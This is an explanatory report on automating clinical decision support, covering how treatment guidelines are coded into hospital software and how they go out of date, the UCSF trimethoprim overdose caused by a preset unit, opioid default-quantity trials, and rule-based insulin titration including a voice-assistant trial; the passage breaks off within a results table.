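# Automating clinical decision support: the risks with fixed protocols and with treatment guidelines that change

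## How treatment rules are put into hospital software, and how fast guidelines change

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists advice, warnings, preset values or ready-made orders for a particular patient while they work. It dates from the 1970s, when the programs ran separately from the hospital's other systems. Today most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the system a hospital or clinic uses to store patient data and place orders. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which people write IF-THEN rules, the software checks them against the patient's data, and the clinician sees the result and decides.

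The rules reach clinicians in a few standard forms. An order set is a prepared list of orders for one condition or procedure, with some already ticked. A doctor admitting a patient with pneumonia might open one that includes orders for a chest X-ray, an antibiotic, oxygen and nursing care. A default is a value that stands unless the clinician changes it, such as the 500 milligrams already filled in when a paracetamol order opens. An alert is a message that appears when a patient's data or a new order meets set conditions, such as when a doctor orders penicillin for someone with a recorded penicillin allergy.

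Clinicians can override most alerts by dismissing the message and continuing. After seeing many irrelevant alerts, they tend to dismiss important ones too, which is called alert fatigue. A hard stop blocks the order, so clinicians cannot override it. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, an analysis of prescribing for children, grades decision support on a five-step scale from no support to a hard stop.

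These rules come from either fixed protocols or treatment guidelines. A fixed protocol is a procedure with set inputs, steps and limits that a hospital intends to keep the same between planned reviews. Sutton and colleagues give an example from a children's cardiac intensive care unit, where the ordering software limited the scheduling of common blood panels to a 24-hour interval. The projected saving was $717,538 a year, and neither deaths nor length of stay rose. A treatment guideline is a set of recommendations published by a professional or public body, which revises it as evidence or policy changes. One example is advice on who should take aspirin to prevent a first heart attack.

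### From a published sentence to a running rule

Aspirin makes blood clots less likely and bleeding more likely, so whether to recommend it depends on a patient's risk of each. In April 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care, revised its recommendation. It now favours an individual decision about starting low-dose aspirin for adults aged 40 to 59 who have a ten-year cardiovascular disease risk of 10% or more, are "not at increased risk for bleeding" and are willing to take the drug daily. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, sponsors CDS Connect, a public library of coded rules. One of the library's manuals, AHRQ's *US Preventive Services Task Force Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2024), documents how a team turned the recommendation into software.

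A treatment recommendation passes through four levels on its way into hospital software. *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* (Michaels, Chehab and Hangsleben, 2025) describes these levels with examples. At the first level, the recommendation is prose in a journal article. At the second, it is a flow diagram or decision tree that people can still read. At the third, it is code with standard definitions of every data item, and at the fourth, it is a live rule in one hospital's record system.

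The first step is to interpret the guideline's wording. Age is easy to code, but no health record has a field for "increased risk for bleeding". AHRQ translates the phrase into a list of exceptions: past bleeding in the gut or skull, a low platelet count, a bleeding disorder, liver disease, end-stage kidney disease, or treatment with another anticoagulant. The algorithm should identify these patients, and a clinician can record the exception when it misses one. The list also includes a life expectancy under ten years and the patient's refusal, which a doctor learns only by asking.

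Even the spelled-out list can be interpreted in different ways. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* tested the wording of drug labels for clarity and "codability". It gave "liver disease" as one example of an unclear term, because only some of the diagnoses it covers put a given patient at risk. It also faulted "impaired renal function" for lacking a cut-off value. Someone on the software team has to choose which diagnoses count, and that choice does not appear in the guideline.

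Vague wording in guidelines causes problems even before anyone turns them into software. Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time, according to research by Grol and colleagues reviewed in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*. The two decisive questions in *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, a checklist for finding such defects, are whether a recommendation makes clear what to do and when to do it. A human reader can use judgment to interpret a phrase like "if clinically appropriate", but a programmer has to replace it with something definite.

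The next step is to choose which codes a rule checks for and where in the record it checks. Programmers group the codes for one concept into a value set, so that a rule about bleeding disorders covers every diagnosis code the team counts as a bleeding disorder. The codes help only if clinicians have entered them in the expected place. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule that prompted doctors to vaccinate patients without a spleen, who are prone to infection. The rule checked the problem list, the record's summary of a patient's conditions. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% did not have it on their problem list, so the rule missed them.

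A companion manual on cholesterol-lowering drugs, AHRQ's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of CVD in Adults* (2024), describes a similar decision about a numeric value, the patient's cardiovascular risk score. Hospitals calculate this score with different versions of the standard equations, so the rule accepts results from either of two calculators. It searches up to six years of records and uses the most recent score. A patient with no newer result could get advice based on a risk estimate nearly six years old.

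Once the data are settled, the team writes the logic and chooses when it runs. The aspirin rule can run when a new risk score arrives, when a clinician opens the record, when a patient registers for a visit, or overnight before the next day's appointments. AHRQ illustrates the first option with an invented patient, Ms. Epsilon, aged 55, whose estimated risk rises from 8.3% to 10.9% after a cholesterol test. Because her risk now exceeds the 10% threshold, the software recommends that she start aspirin. That is stronger than the Task Force's advice, which was to make an individual decision. The manual does call for shared decision-making elsewhere, but the example shows how easily a guideline's qualifications can be lost when it is turned into software.

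AHRQ's plan calls for automated test cases and a manual review of the rule. AHRQ then expects each health system to adapt the rule to its own software and test it again in real clinical work. Drawing on interviews with 38 people, including clinicians, guideline writers and software vendors, Michaels and colleagues list five recurring problems, among them unclear language and absent or inadequate testing and feedback.

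In April 2022, the Task Force revised its aspirin advice, recommending against starting aspirin at 60 or older and dropping its earlier advice on aspirin and colorectal cancer. According to the aspirin manual's change log, AHRQ's yearly update that September altered only the manual's wording and arrangement. AHRQ added the new recommendation in August 2023, sixteen months after the Task Force had published it. The update to the statin manual came about a year after the Task Force revised its statin recommendation, which HCPLive's *USPSTF Reaffirms Endorsement for Statin Use in Primary Prevention Settings* dates to August 23, 2022. These delays occurred in publicly funded rules with a named team and an annual schedule. A hospital that borrows one of these rules must then update its own copy, which takes staff hours, as the palivizumab case in Philadelphia shows.

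Informatics researchers have worked on shortening this path for decades. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, found 26 studies on turning guideline text into computable form, one of which compared six formal languages. More recent proposals start with the people who write the guideline. In *Development of computable guidelines*, Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) propose including software specialists on the guideline panel from the start, giving each recommendation its own identifier, and recording which version of the code matches which version of the text. With such a record, a hospital could at least identify which of its rules a revision affects.

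### The case for fixed protocols

The aspirin rule shows why fixed protocols look safer to automate than guidelines, which have many conditions, vague terms and exceptions, and are revised over time. A fixed protocol has few inputs, a right answer that someone can check, and a source that doesn't change.

The blood-panel limit fits the first description well. A tester needs to know which panel the doctor wants and when, can list the possible cases in an afternoon, and can settle any dispute by checking the time. For the aspirin rule, a tester can confirm that the message appears for a 55-year-old at 10.9% risk and does not appear for a 62-year-old. The tester can't confirm whether the 55-year-old should take aspirin, because the Task Force left that decision to the patient and the doctor, and two people with identical records may reasonably choose differently.

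Still, the difference between fixed protocols and changing guidelines is one of degree. Many protocols began as somebody's reading of a guideline, and even if the text of a rule is meant to stay fixed, the drug codes, record fields and working habits it depends on can change. When a rule uses few inputs, a single wrong one also matters more. The argument therefore needs testing against what has happened in hospitals, which is easier if we separate the ways a rule can go wrong.

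### Three ways to fail

Some rules are wrong from the day they go live. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases from various healthcare organizations in which a rule mishandled the route of a drug, such as by mouth, by injection or on the skin. A common cause was a value set (the list of entries a rule checks against) that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. A rule meant for tablets and injections may then treat an eye drop as equivalent. Depending on the rule, either an alert appeared when it should not have or a needed alert did not appear.

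Other rules fail because something around them changes. At the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, one alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. In April 2023 staff began overriding it much more often. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that a technical group found no error in the logic and no change to the software over the study period. But hospital policy had changed around that time, and Mayo no longer required everyone to wear a mask against COVID-19. The alert was also originally a tool for infection-control administrators, and the hospital only later made it interrupt nurses and doctors. A panel of more than thirty decision-support specialists did not recognize it, which is less surprising given that the hospital had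 about 3,125 alert records, roughly 1,500 of them interruptive.

Both the miscoded drug route and the isolation alert are malfunctions, cases in which decision support does not do what its designers intended. A stale rule is different. It runs exactly as written, although the body behind the guidance has changed or withdrawn it. A clinic that kept a rule built on the Task Force's 2016 aspirin advice through 2022 would have had working software and outdated medicine. (Al Wahsh and colleagues use "malfunction" more broadly, for any undesired output, and count changed recommendations among its causes.)

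A sudden change in how often an alert appears can reveal a malfunction, as when a rising line on a chart led the Mayo team to the isolation alert. Monitoring alert frequency doesn't reveal an outdated rule, because the alert keeps appearing as often as it did before the guideline changed. To find the rule, someone has to track changes to the guideline and know which rules depend on it. Sutton and colleagues report that maintenance is often neglected and that even the most advanced institutions struggle to keep their rules current.

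### How fast guidance ages

How much of this monitoring a hospital needs depends on how quickly guidelines go out of date. The usual advice to review guidelines every three to five years comes from Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*. They assessed 17 guidelines the agency had published that were still in circulation, by surveying the 170 members of the original panels (71% replied) and searching the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion on the last. They estimated that 10% of the guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. *Median life span of a cohort* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2014) found a similar median life span, about 60 months, for guidelines from the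 UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

Guidelines rest on systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a question and also go out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures for signals that they needed updating, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or new information about harm. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of reviews had one within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published. Reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date 2.7 times as fast as others. The team judged the signals without specialists in each subject, so some of them might not have led a guideline panel to change its recommendations.

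For software, it is more useful to track how fast individual recommendations go out of date than whole guidelines, because a rule usually encodes one recommendation. Of 113 recommendations drawn from four Spanish national guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four, a loss of between 6% and 8% a year. However, reviewers counted a recommendation as outdated once they found a single study that could trigger an update, and they agreed poorly on which studies those were. Of the 25 outdated recommendations, new evidence changed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression.

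Comparing successive editions of a guideline shows how often panels actually change their recommendations. Mark Neuman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania traced 619 of the strongest recommendations in 11 American cardiology guidelines. HCPLive reported that panels kept 495 in a later edition, downgraded or reversed 57, and omitted 67. Panels were most likely to keep recommendations supported by several randomized trials.

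Guidelines can change much faster. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 recommendations that NICE kept under continuous review between March 2020 and August 2022, with weekly searches for new evidence. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, and the median for those about drugs was 335 days. NICE updated or withdrew recommendations at a rate of 0.00155 a day, or about 0.56 a year, roughly eight times the Spanish rate. Part of the gap arises because the NICE figure includes editorial corrections and new analyses that left the advice unchanged. The pandemic accounts for much of the rest. Once NICE had decided on an update, it took 29 days on average to publish it, and every hospital with a rule based on the old text then had to review that rule.

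### An illustrative model of outdated rules

A small calculation shows what such rates mean for a hospital's library of rules. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that each recommendation goes out of date independently, at a constant rate of r a year. The chance that it is still current t years after the last refresh is then e^(−rt). If the hospital refreshes all its rules every T years, the share that is outdated, averaged over the whole cycle, is

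1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

The Spanish figures suggest r = 0.07 for ordinary guidance, and the NICE figures suggest r = 0.5 for a field in upheaval.

| Refresh interval | Average share outdated, r = 0.07 | Average share outdated, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 21% |
| 2 years | 7% | 37% |
| 5 years | 16% | 63% |

The hospital would have to refresh the fast-moving rules about every fifteen weeks to hold them to the 7% that a two-year cycle achieves for ordinary ones. A single review schedule for all content therefore wastes effort on the stable rules or neglects the fast-moving ones. There is separate evidence from children's hospitals and from Vanderbilt on how often hospitals should review order sets in practice.

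At the slow rate of r = 0.07, a single rule has a 13% chance of being outdated two years after a refresh. But an order set that draws on 15 such rules has an 88% chance of containing at least one outdated item, because the chance that all 15 are still current is only e^(−0.07 × 2 × 15), or 0.12. A doctor who opens the set sees one list that doesn't mark which items are outdated.

The model gives every outdated item the same weight, although an outdated follow-up interval and an outdated drug dose can differ enormously in the harm they do. The Spanish study also found many recommendations due for an update but only one that had changed direction. The model further assumes that recommendations expire one by one at a steady rate, which the NICE data contradict. At a constant rate of 0.00155 a day, the median recommendation would have lasted about 450 days. The observed median was 739 days, and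 another quarter of the recommendations expired within the next six weeks, which suggests that they are revised and withdrawn in batches. When revisions are linked, a hospital may go for long stretches with nothing outdated and then find a whole order set wrong at once. The 88% therefore overstates how often a set has an outdated item and understates how many items become outdated together.

Last, in the model, every refresh brings all the rules up to date. But AHRQ updated the aspirin manual on schedule in September 2022, five months after the Task Force changed its advice, and the old recommendation stayed in the manual for another eleven months.

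## Default doses: an overdose in San Francisco and trials of default quantities

In 2013, a preset unit led to a 39-fold overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), even though a default dose is one of the simplest kinds of decision support. It has no conditions to interpret, so if fixed protocols are safer to automate than guidelines, defaults should be among the safest features of an electronic health record.

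### A unit mistake at UCSF

A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He normally took one tablet of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic sold as Septra, twice a day. That evening a nurse gave him about 39 tablets at once. Robert Wachter, then head of UCSF's hospital medicine division, later interviewed the staff involved and described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. He told UCSF (2015) he was struck that the error happened in a "completely wired environment", where computers handled every step from the order to the bedside.

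Doctors can order a drug for a child in total milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which the software multiplies by the child's weight. According to a commentary that AHRQ published in March 2013, the weight-based method is standard in pediatrics and a known source of error. In a US database of medication errors from 2006 and 2007, a third of the errors involving children concerned the dose or quantity, a much larger share than among adults.

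The boy weighed about 38.6 kilograms. The doctor typed 160, meaning 160 milligrams, which according to UCSF's dosing guide is the amount of trimethoprim in one double-strength tablet. But the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, and the doctor did not realize it, says Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* The software therefore calculated:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

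The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) puts the number the boy took at 38.5, and Wachter rounds it to 39.

The two 160s cancel, so the number of tablets equals the boy's weight in kilograms. With any drug, this slip multiplies the intended dose by the patient's weight in kilograms. The opposite slip, typing a per-kilogram figure while the screen is set to plain milligrams, divides the dose by the same number. A 38.6-kilogram child who needed 4 milligrams per kilogram would get 4 milligrams instead of 154, without the large number of tablets that could alert a nurse to an overdose.

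### How the order passed every check

Wachter says in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the hospital had about five or six chances to catch the order after the doctor entered it. The first two were software alerts that the dose was an overdose, one shown to the doctor and then one to the pharmacist. Each of them clicked the alert away.

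The doctor and the pharmacist were both used to dismissing such messages. According to Wachter, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts in a month, and its pharmacists received 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. The pharmacist was handling them in a room the size of a motor home, shared with three colleagues. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, recalled another reason from the book, which was that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the order was part of some new research protocol.

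In the past, a pharmacy technician would have poured the tablets out of a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. UCSF had given this job to a $7 million robot, which dispensed the full quantity.

The tablets then reached a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. The number seemed high to her. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. Wachter says she did not want to look foolish and believed her barcode scanner would confirm whether the dose was right.

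A bedside scan compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order in the record. It catches the wrong drug, the wrong patient, or a quantity that differs from the order, but it does not check whether the order makes sense. When the nurse scanned the first tablet, the system showed that she needed 38 more, which she took as confirmation.

The boy swallowed them all. The staff discovered the error only after he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. UCSF fired no one, and it decided to discuss the case openly because other hospitals were seeing similar errors as they adopted the same kind of software.

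Wachter describes the case with the Swiss cheese model, a standard picture in safety research in which each check is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. A rough calculation shows why the checks gave less protection than their number suggests. If five independent checks each caught nine bad orders in ten, together they would miss one in 100,000. But the robot and the scan only reproduce or confirm the order, so they can't catch a mistake in it. That leaves the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse. If the doctor and the pharmacist each heed one alert in ten, and the nurse catches nine bad orders in ten, the three together miss 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 of bad orders, or about 8%.

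The earlier steps influenced the nurse's judgment, as each added check made the next person a little less inclined to object. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she told Wachter that the system around her kept giving her signals that it was right.

### Blocking an extreme dose

Both alerts at UCSF were correct but easy to dismiss. PSQH's *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops* describes a fatal case with the same weakness. A doctor ordered the conventional form of amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, at a dose suited to a lipid-based form and more than three times the conventional maximum. The computer displayed a message to verify that the dose did not exceed 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, but it vanished when the doctor pressed Enter. The pharmacist also missed the error. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died within three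 hours of receiving the drug.

One remedy is to make the doctor do more than press a key. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that requires a doctor who enters an out-of-range dose to type the dose again. Its designers chose this over asking for a reason because a doctor can have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the number.

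Retyping a dose catches typing slips well, but it probably would not have caught the error at UCSF. The doctor meant to type 160 and would have typed it again, because the mistake was in the unit. Asking the doctor to type the total dose, 6,176 milligrams or 38.6 tablets, would have been much more likely to catch the error.

A hard stop would have been more reliable. UCSF's guide includes an intravenous regimen of 15 milligrams of trimethoprim per kilogram a day for pneumocystis pneumonia, a serious lung infection. The boy's order came to 160 milligrams per kilogram in a single dose, more than ten times that daily amount. A hospital could set a hard stop at twice the daily amount and almost never block a legitimate order. This limit suits automation as well as the blood-panel limit does, and it can stay in place when guidelines raise or lower the ordinary dose.

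### What Pennsylvania's hospitals reported

The UCSF overdose was a single extreme case, so it cannot show how defaults usually go wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), an independent state agency that collects reports of medical errors, published a broader review the same year. Its analysts started from 1,249 reports of events between June 2004 and February 2013, according to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*. They selected the 487 containing the word "default" and confirmed that 324 of them concerned default values in record software.

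The analysts counted 200 wrong-time errors, 71 wrong-dose errors and 28 errors in which the software automatically stopped a treatment that should have continued. A wrong-time error can occur when a doctor orders an antibiotic to start at once but the software fills in the time of the next scheduled round, perhaps the following morning.

In 128 reports, someone had failed to change a default. Bernard, in *Are Computerized Physician Orders a Safety Risk?*, also lists 19 cases in which the software replaced what the user had entered with a wrong value, and 16 in which it filled in wrong values after the user left a form incomplete. The Authority advised hospitals to check whether users can easily tell the values they typed from those the software supplied. At UCSF, the doctor had entered the number and the software had supplied the unit, and the two looked like a single entry.

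Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients* reported that 97% of the events caused no harm and that four did, two of which required hospital care. The review can't show how often defaults cause errors, because it doesn't count the orders in which the default was right. It also depends on staff noticing a problem, reporting it and using the word "default". A report on the UCSF overdose could easily have described a wrong dose and a dismissed alert without that word.

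In an interview with AHRQ, Wachter similarly says he thinks the share of medication errors caused by technology is probably higher than the 6% that Gordon Schiff's group found among about 100,000 reported errors. If a doctor ignores an important alert after 57 others that day, Wachter would count the result as a harm caused by technology, but he thinks few people would record it that way. He still says that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerized ordering or barcodes.

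Default frequencies can be as dangerous as default doses. In a case that AHRQ published, a busy trainee doctor who was unfamiliar with the ordering system prescribed phenytoin, a drug for seizures. The default frequency made the prescription 500 milligrams three times a day, much more than normal. The doctor overrode an alert, the hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode one as well, and the community pharmacy did not question the prescription. The patient developed toxicity but recovered.

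The hospital then changed the default to once a day, which prevents a repeat of that error but makes another one easier to make. Some patients take phenytoin in small doses three times a day. A doctor who orders 100 milligrams for one of them and overlooks the new default prescribes a third of the intended daily amount, which could leave the patient's seizures uncontrolled. An empty frequency box that the doctor must fill in would avoid both errors but add a few seconds to every order.

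### Trials of smaller opioid prescriptions

Hospitals have also used defaults deliberately to influence what doctors prescribe. After an injury or an operation, patients often go home with opioid painkillers, and leftover tablets can lead to misuse, overdose or sale. Several research teams have tested whether a lower default quantity leads doctors to prescribe fewer tablets.

Montoy and colleagues (2020), summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, ran a randomized study of default opioid quantities in two California emergency departments. Every four weeks for 20 weeks, each department received a randomly chosen default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or no default. The team also recorded prescribing for eight weeks before and eight weeks after, when the departments used their ordinary defaults of 12 and 20 tablets. Doctors decided whether to prescribe an opioid and could change the quantity freely. The analysis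 covered 4,320 prescriptions.

Each extra tablet in the default quantity was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed, according to The Hospitalist. ConsultantLive reports the differences between a default of 5 and three larger defaults, which can be compared with the differences predicted by that slope.

| Default compared with 5 tablets | Extra tablets predicted at 0.19 each | Extra tablets observed (95% confidence interval) |
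|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| 15 | 1.9 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| 20 | 2.85 | 2.9 (2.1 to 3.8) |

The slope fits the two larger defaults well. Raising the default from 5 to 10 looks to have a bigger effect than predicted, and raising it from 10 to 15 seems to add nothing, although the intervals are wide enough that the relationship could be a straight line. In one comparison, the lower default was associated with 1.4 more tablets.

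Because the same departments worked under several defaults, differences between hospitals matter less. But five periods in two departments make only ten randomized blocks, far fewer independent tests than 4,320 prescriptions might suggest. The team also did not randomize the default of 20, which was one department's normal setting.

In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, Delgado and colleagues (2018) had reported a shift in the same direction in two other emergency departments. After a default of 10 tablets replaced a box in which doctors typed the number, prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% of the total. Those for 20 fell from 22.8% to 16.1%, and those for 11 to 19 fell from 33.5% to 20.1%.

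Those two declines add up to 20.1 percentage points, while the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose by 22.7 points. The other 2.6 points must have come from prescriptions for fewer than 10 tablets or more than 20. If some were for fewer than 10, the default also made a few small prescriptions larger, the opposite of its purpose.

The largest of these trials found a smaller effect. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* randomized 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments and covered 21,331 prescriptions. A uniform default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. Patients' use of health services did not differ significantly. This is mildly reassuring, since patients left in pain might have come back for more treatment, but the trial also did not show that the default improved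 their health.

Changing a default can have a stronger effect when the old number was far above what patients need. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) studied 237 adolescents and young adults who had their tonsils removed. The team first measured how many doses such patients took, then used that data to cut the default from 30 doses to 12. Prescribing shifted by 46 percentage points relative to controls. The trial was not randomized, and the surgeons may also have been more willing to change than doctors in a busy emergency department.

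Some hospitals announce the change to the default quantity. This makes its effect harder to interpret, because doctors who have just read a message about opioid prescribing may write smaller prescriptions whatever the default is. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024) evaluated an announced cut in UCSF's own emergency department in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*.

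Another option is to remove the default. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared the four months before and after an emergency department in Memphis deleted the default quantity for its most prescribed opioid, and found that prescribing fell. They were concerned that a number meant to save time may lead doctors to prescribe more than they would otherwise think necessary. Because the study covered one hospital and had no control group, prescribing may already have been falling for other reasons.

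### Why clinicians leave defaults alone

The opioid studies are consistent with at least two explanations. Doctors may accept the number on the screen because it saves a little time when the waiting room is full, or they may read it as advice, assuming that someone at the hospital chose it for a reason. Either could have led a doctor in Delgado's departments to prescribe 10 tablets instead of 15. The difference matters for safety because making a box easier to edit helps only when doctors accept the default to save time.

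Trust in technology makes the second explanation stronger. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because "we’ve gotten so used to it being righter than we are". Deferring is usually sensible, since defaults are usually right and a doctor who questioned each one would have little time for other work. But it gives clinicians little practice at spotting a wrong default.

Neither explanation quite fits the UCSF doctor, who didn't notice that the unit was set to milligrams per kilogram. A default has the most effect when clinicians have no view of the right value or don't notice that there is a choice, which helps to explain why the effect varies so much. In Montoy's study, doctors had opinions about the number they were looking at, and the average prescription moved by only about a fifth of the change in the default. At UCSF, the doctor was paying attention to the dose, and the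 preset unit determined the whole outcome.

Lowering the default opioid quantity reduces prescribing because many doctors leave the default in place, and they will do the same with a wrong one. Unlike a doctor's mistake, which affects one patient at a time, a wrong default affects every patient whose doctor doesn't change it, for as long as it stays in the software.

### When the right dose changes

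The UCSF unit setting was a poor fit for that order from the start, but a default can also start out correct and become outdated. Health Data Management's *Study Links Medical Errors to EHR Default Values* notes that nine of the 324 Pennsylvania reports described a default that needed updating to match current clinical practice. That is a small share, but outdated defaults are unlikely to be reported because a dose that was standard last year looks normal to everyone who handles it, unlike a dose given at the wrong hour.

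A default dose can become outdated when the recommended dose changes. In January 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halved the recommended starting dose for women of zolpidem, a widely used sleeping pill, from 10 milligrams to 5 for the ordinary tablet. Women clear the drug more slowly than men, and some still had enough in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. If a hospital's ordering software defaulted to 10 milligrams, that default was now outdated for women and stayed so until someone changed it.

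The checks that failed at UCSF would have been even less useful here. Ten milligrams remained an acceptable dose for women who got no benefit from 5, so an outdated order would not trigger a maximum-dose alert. A hard stop on doses above 10 milligrams would work well against typing errors but would let every outdated order through. The pharmacist would see a familiar order, the robot would dispense one tablet, the barcode would match, and the nurse would have no reason to hesitate.

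In Delgado's departments, a new default led doctors to write about 23 more opioid prescriptions in every 100 for exactly the preset number. If an old default of 10 milligrams had half that effect on zolpidem orders, the software would cause about 11 women in every 100 given the drug to start on twice the recommended dose. This estimate is rough. Doctors may have firmer habits about the dose of a sleeping pill than about the number of painkillers, so the true figure could be well below or above it.

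Correcting the default is easy. The FDA's advice for men allowed a starting dose of either 5 or 10 milligrams, so the software can use a default of 5 milligrams for both sexes without checking the patient's sex. Finding every copy of the old value is harder. The same drug can appear in the general ordering screen, in order sets for different wards and in individual doctors' saved favourites, and a correction in one place may not reach the others.

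Opioid defaults also need updating when guidelines change. *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital system in Philadelphia that reset its defaults to match guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and prescribing fell. In 2022 the CDC revised its opioid guideline. A doctor who opened an order the next day would still have seen the default chosen under the old version.

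## Insulin dosing and prescription renewals run by software

Software can suggest a default dose and leave the rest to the clinician, or it can run a whole protocol, collecting measurements, changing the dose and alerting a clinician when needed. Insulin is the strongest case for automating the whole protocol, because a cheap glucose meter shows within days whether the dose is right.

### A rule for adjusting insulin

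Many people with type 2 diabetes inject basal insulin, a slow-acting form, once a day. Doctors can't predict how much a person will need, so they start with a low dose and titrate it, which means adjusting it in steps based on the blood sugar the patient measures each morning before breakfast. One of the simplest published rules is the 303 algorithm, which Meneghini and colleagues (2007) tested in *The usage of a simplified self-titration dosing guideline*. Every three days, the patient averages the last three morning readings. If the average is below 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), she lowers her dose by 3 units. If it is between 80 and 110, she keeps the same dose, and if it is above 110, she raises it by 3 units.

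Here is how the rule works for an invented patient who starts on 20 units.

| Days | Morning readings (mg/dL) | Average | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 168, 175, 161 | 168 | 23 units |
| 4–6 | 150, 142, 146 | 146 | 26 units |
| 7–9 | 121, 118, 124 | 121 | 29 units |
| 10–12 | 104, 98, 107 | 103 | 29 units |

The patient reaches her target in under two weeks. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that doctors typically adjust insulin at clinic visits three to six months apart. At that pace, the same three increases would span six months to a year.

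The dosing rule is unsafe without limits. Suppose the patient often forgets her injections but reports taking them. Her blood sugar stays high, so the rule adds 3 units every three days, and the dose reaches 50 units within a month. If she then takes the full dose, her blood sugar could fall low enough to make her lose consciousness. A safe rule therefore needs a maximum dose, above which a clinician must decide. It should also not raise the dose when readings or injections are missing from the log.

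An average can also hide a dangerously low reading. Readings of 95, 58 and 93 average 82, so the rule leaves the dose alone despite the 58. The software has to cut the dose at once after any single reading below about 70, and it should stop and send the patient to a clinician if a reading is extremely low or high. With these additions, the protocol has two inputs, the morning readings and the doses taken, and a tester could check every branch in a day.

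Meneghini and colleagues ran a trial of 5,604 people in which either patients adjusted their own insulin using the rule, without software, or doctors adjusted it as usual. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over about three months, fell from 8.5% to 7.9% with the rule and to 8.0% with the doctors. The difference is small, but the rule took much less of the doctors' time.

### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin at home

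Nayak's team at Stanford University put a titration protocol of this kind into an Amazon smart speaker. Patients reported their blood sugar and recent insulin use in a daily conversation of about two minutes, and the speaker told them what dose to take. The AI handled only the conversation. Fixed code calculated the dose using a published algorithm from two American endocrinology associations, and each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, target range and titration instructions.

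The team randomly assigned 32 adults from four primary care clinics to the voice assistant or to usual care and followed them for eight weeks. Patients in usual care also received a speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in an online log.

| Outcome at eight weeks | Voice assistant (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | more than 56 days |
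| Patients who reached their blood sugar goal | 13 | 4 |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Change in morning blood sugar | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

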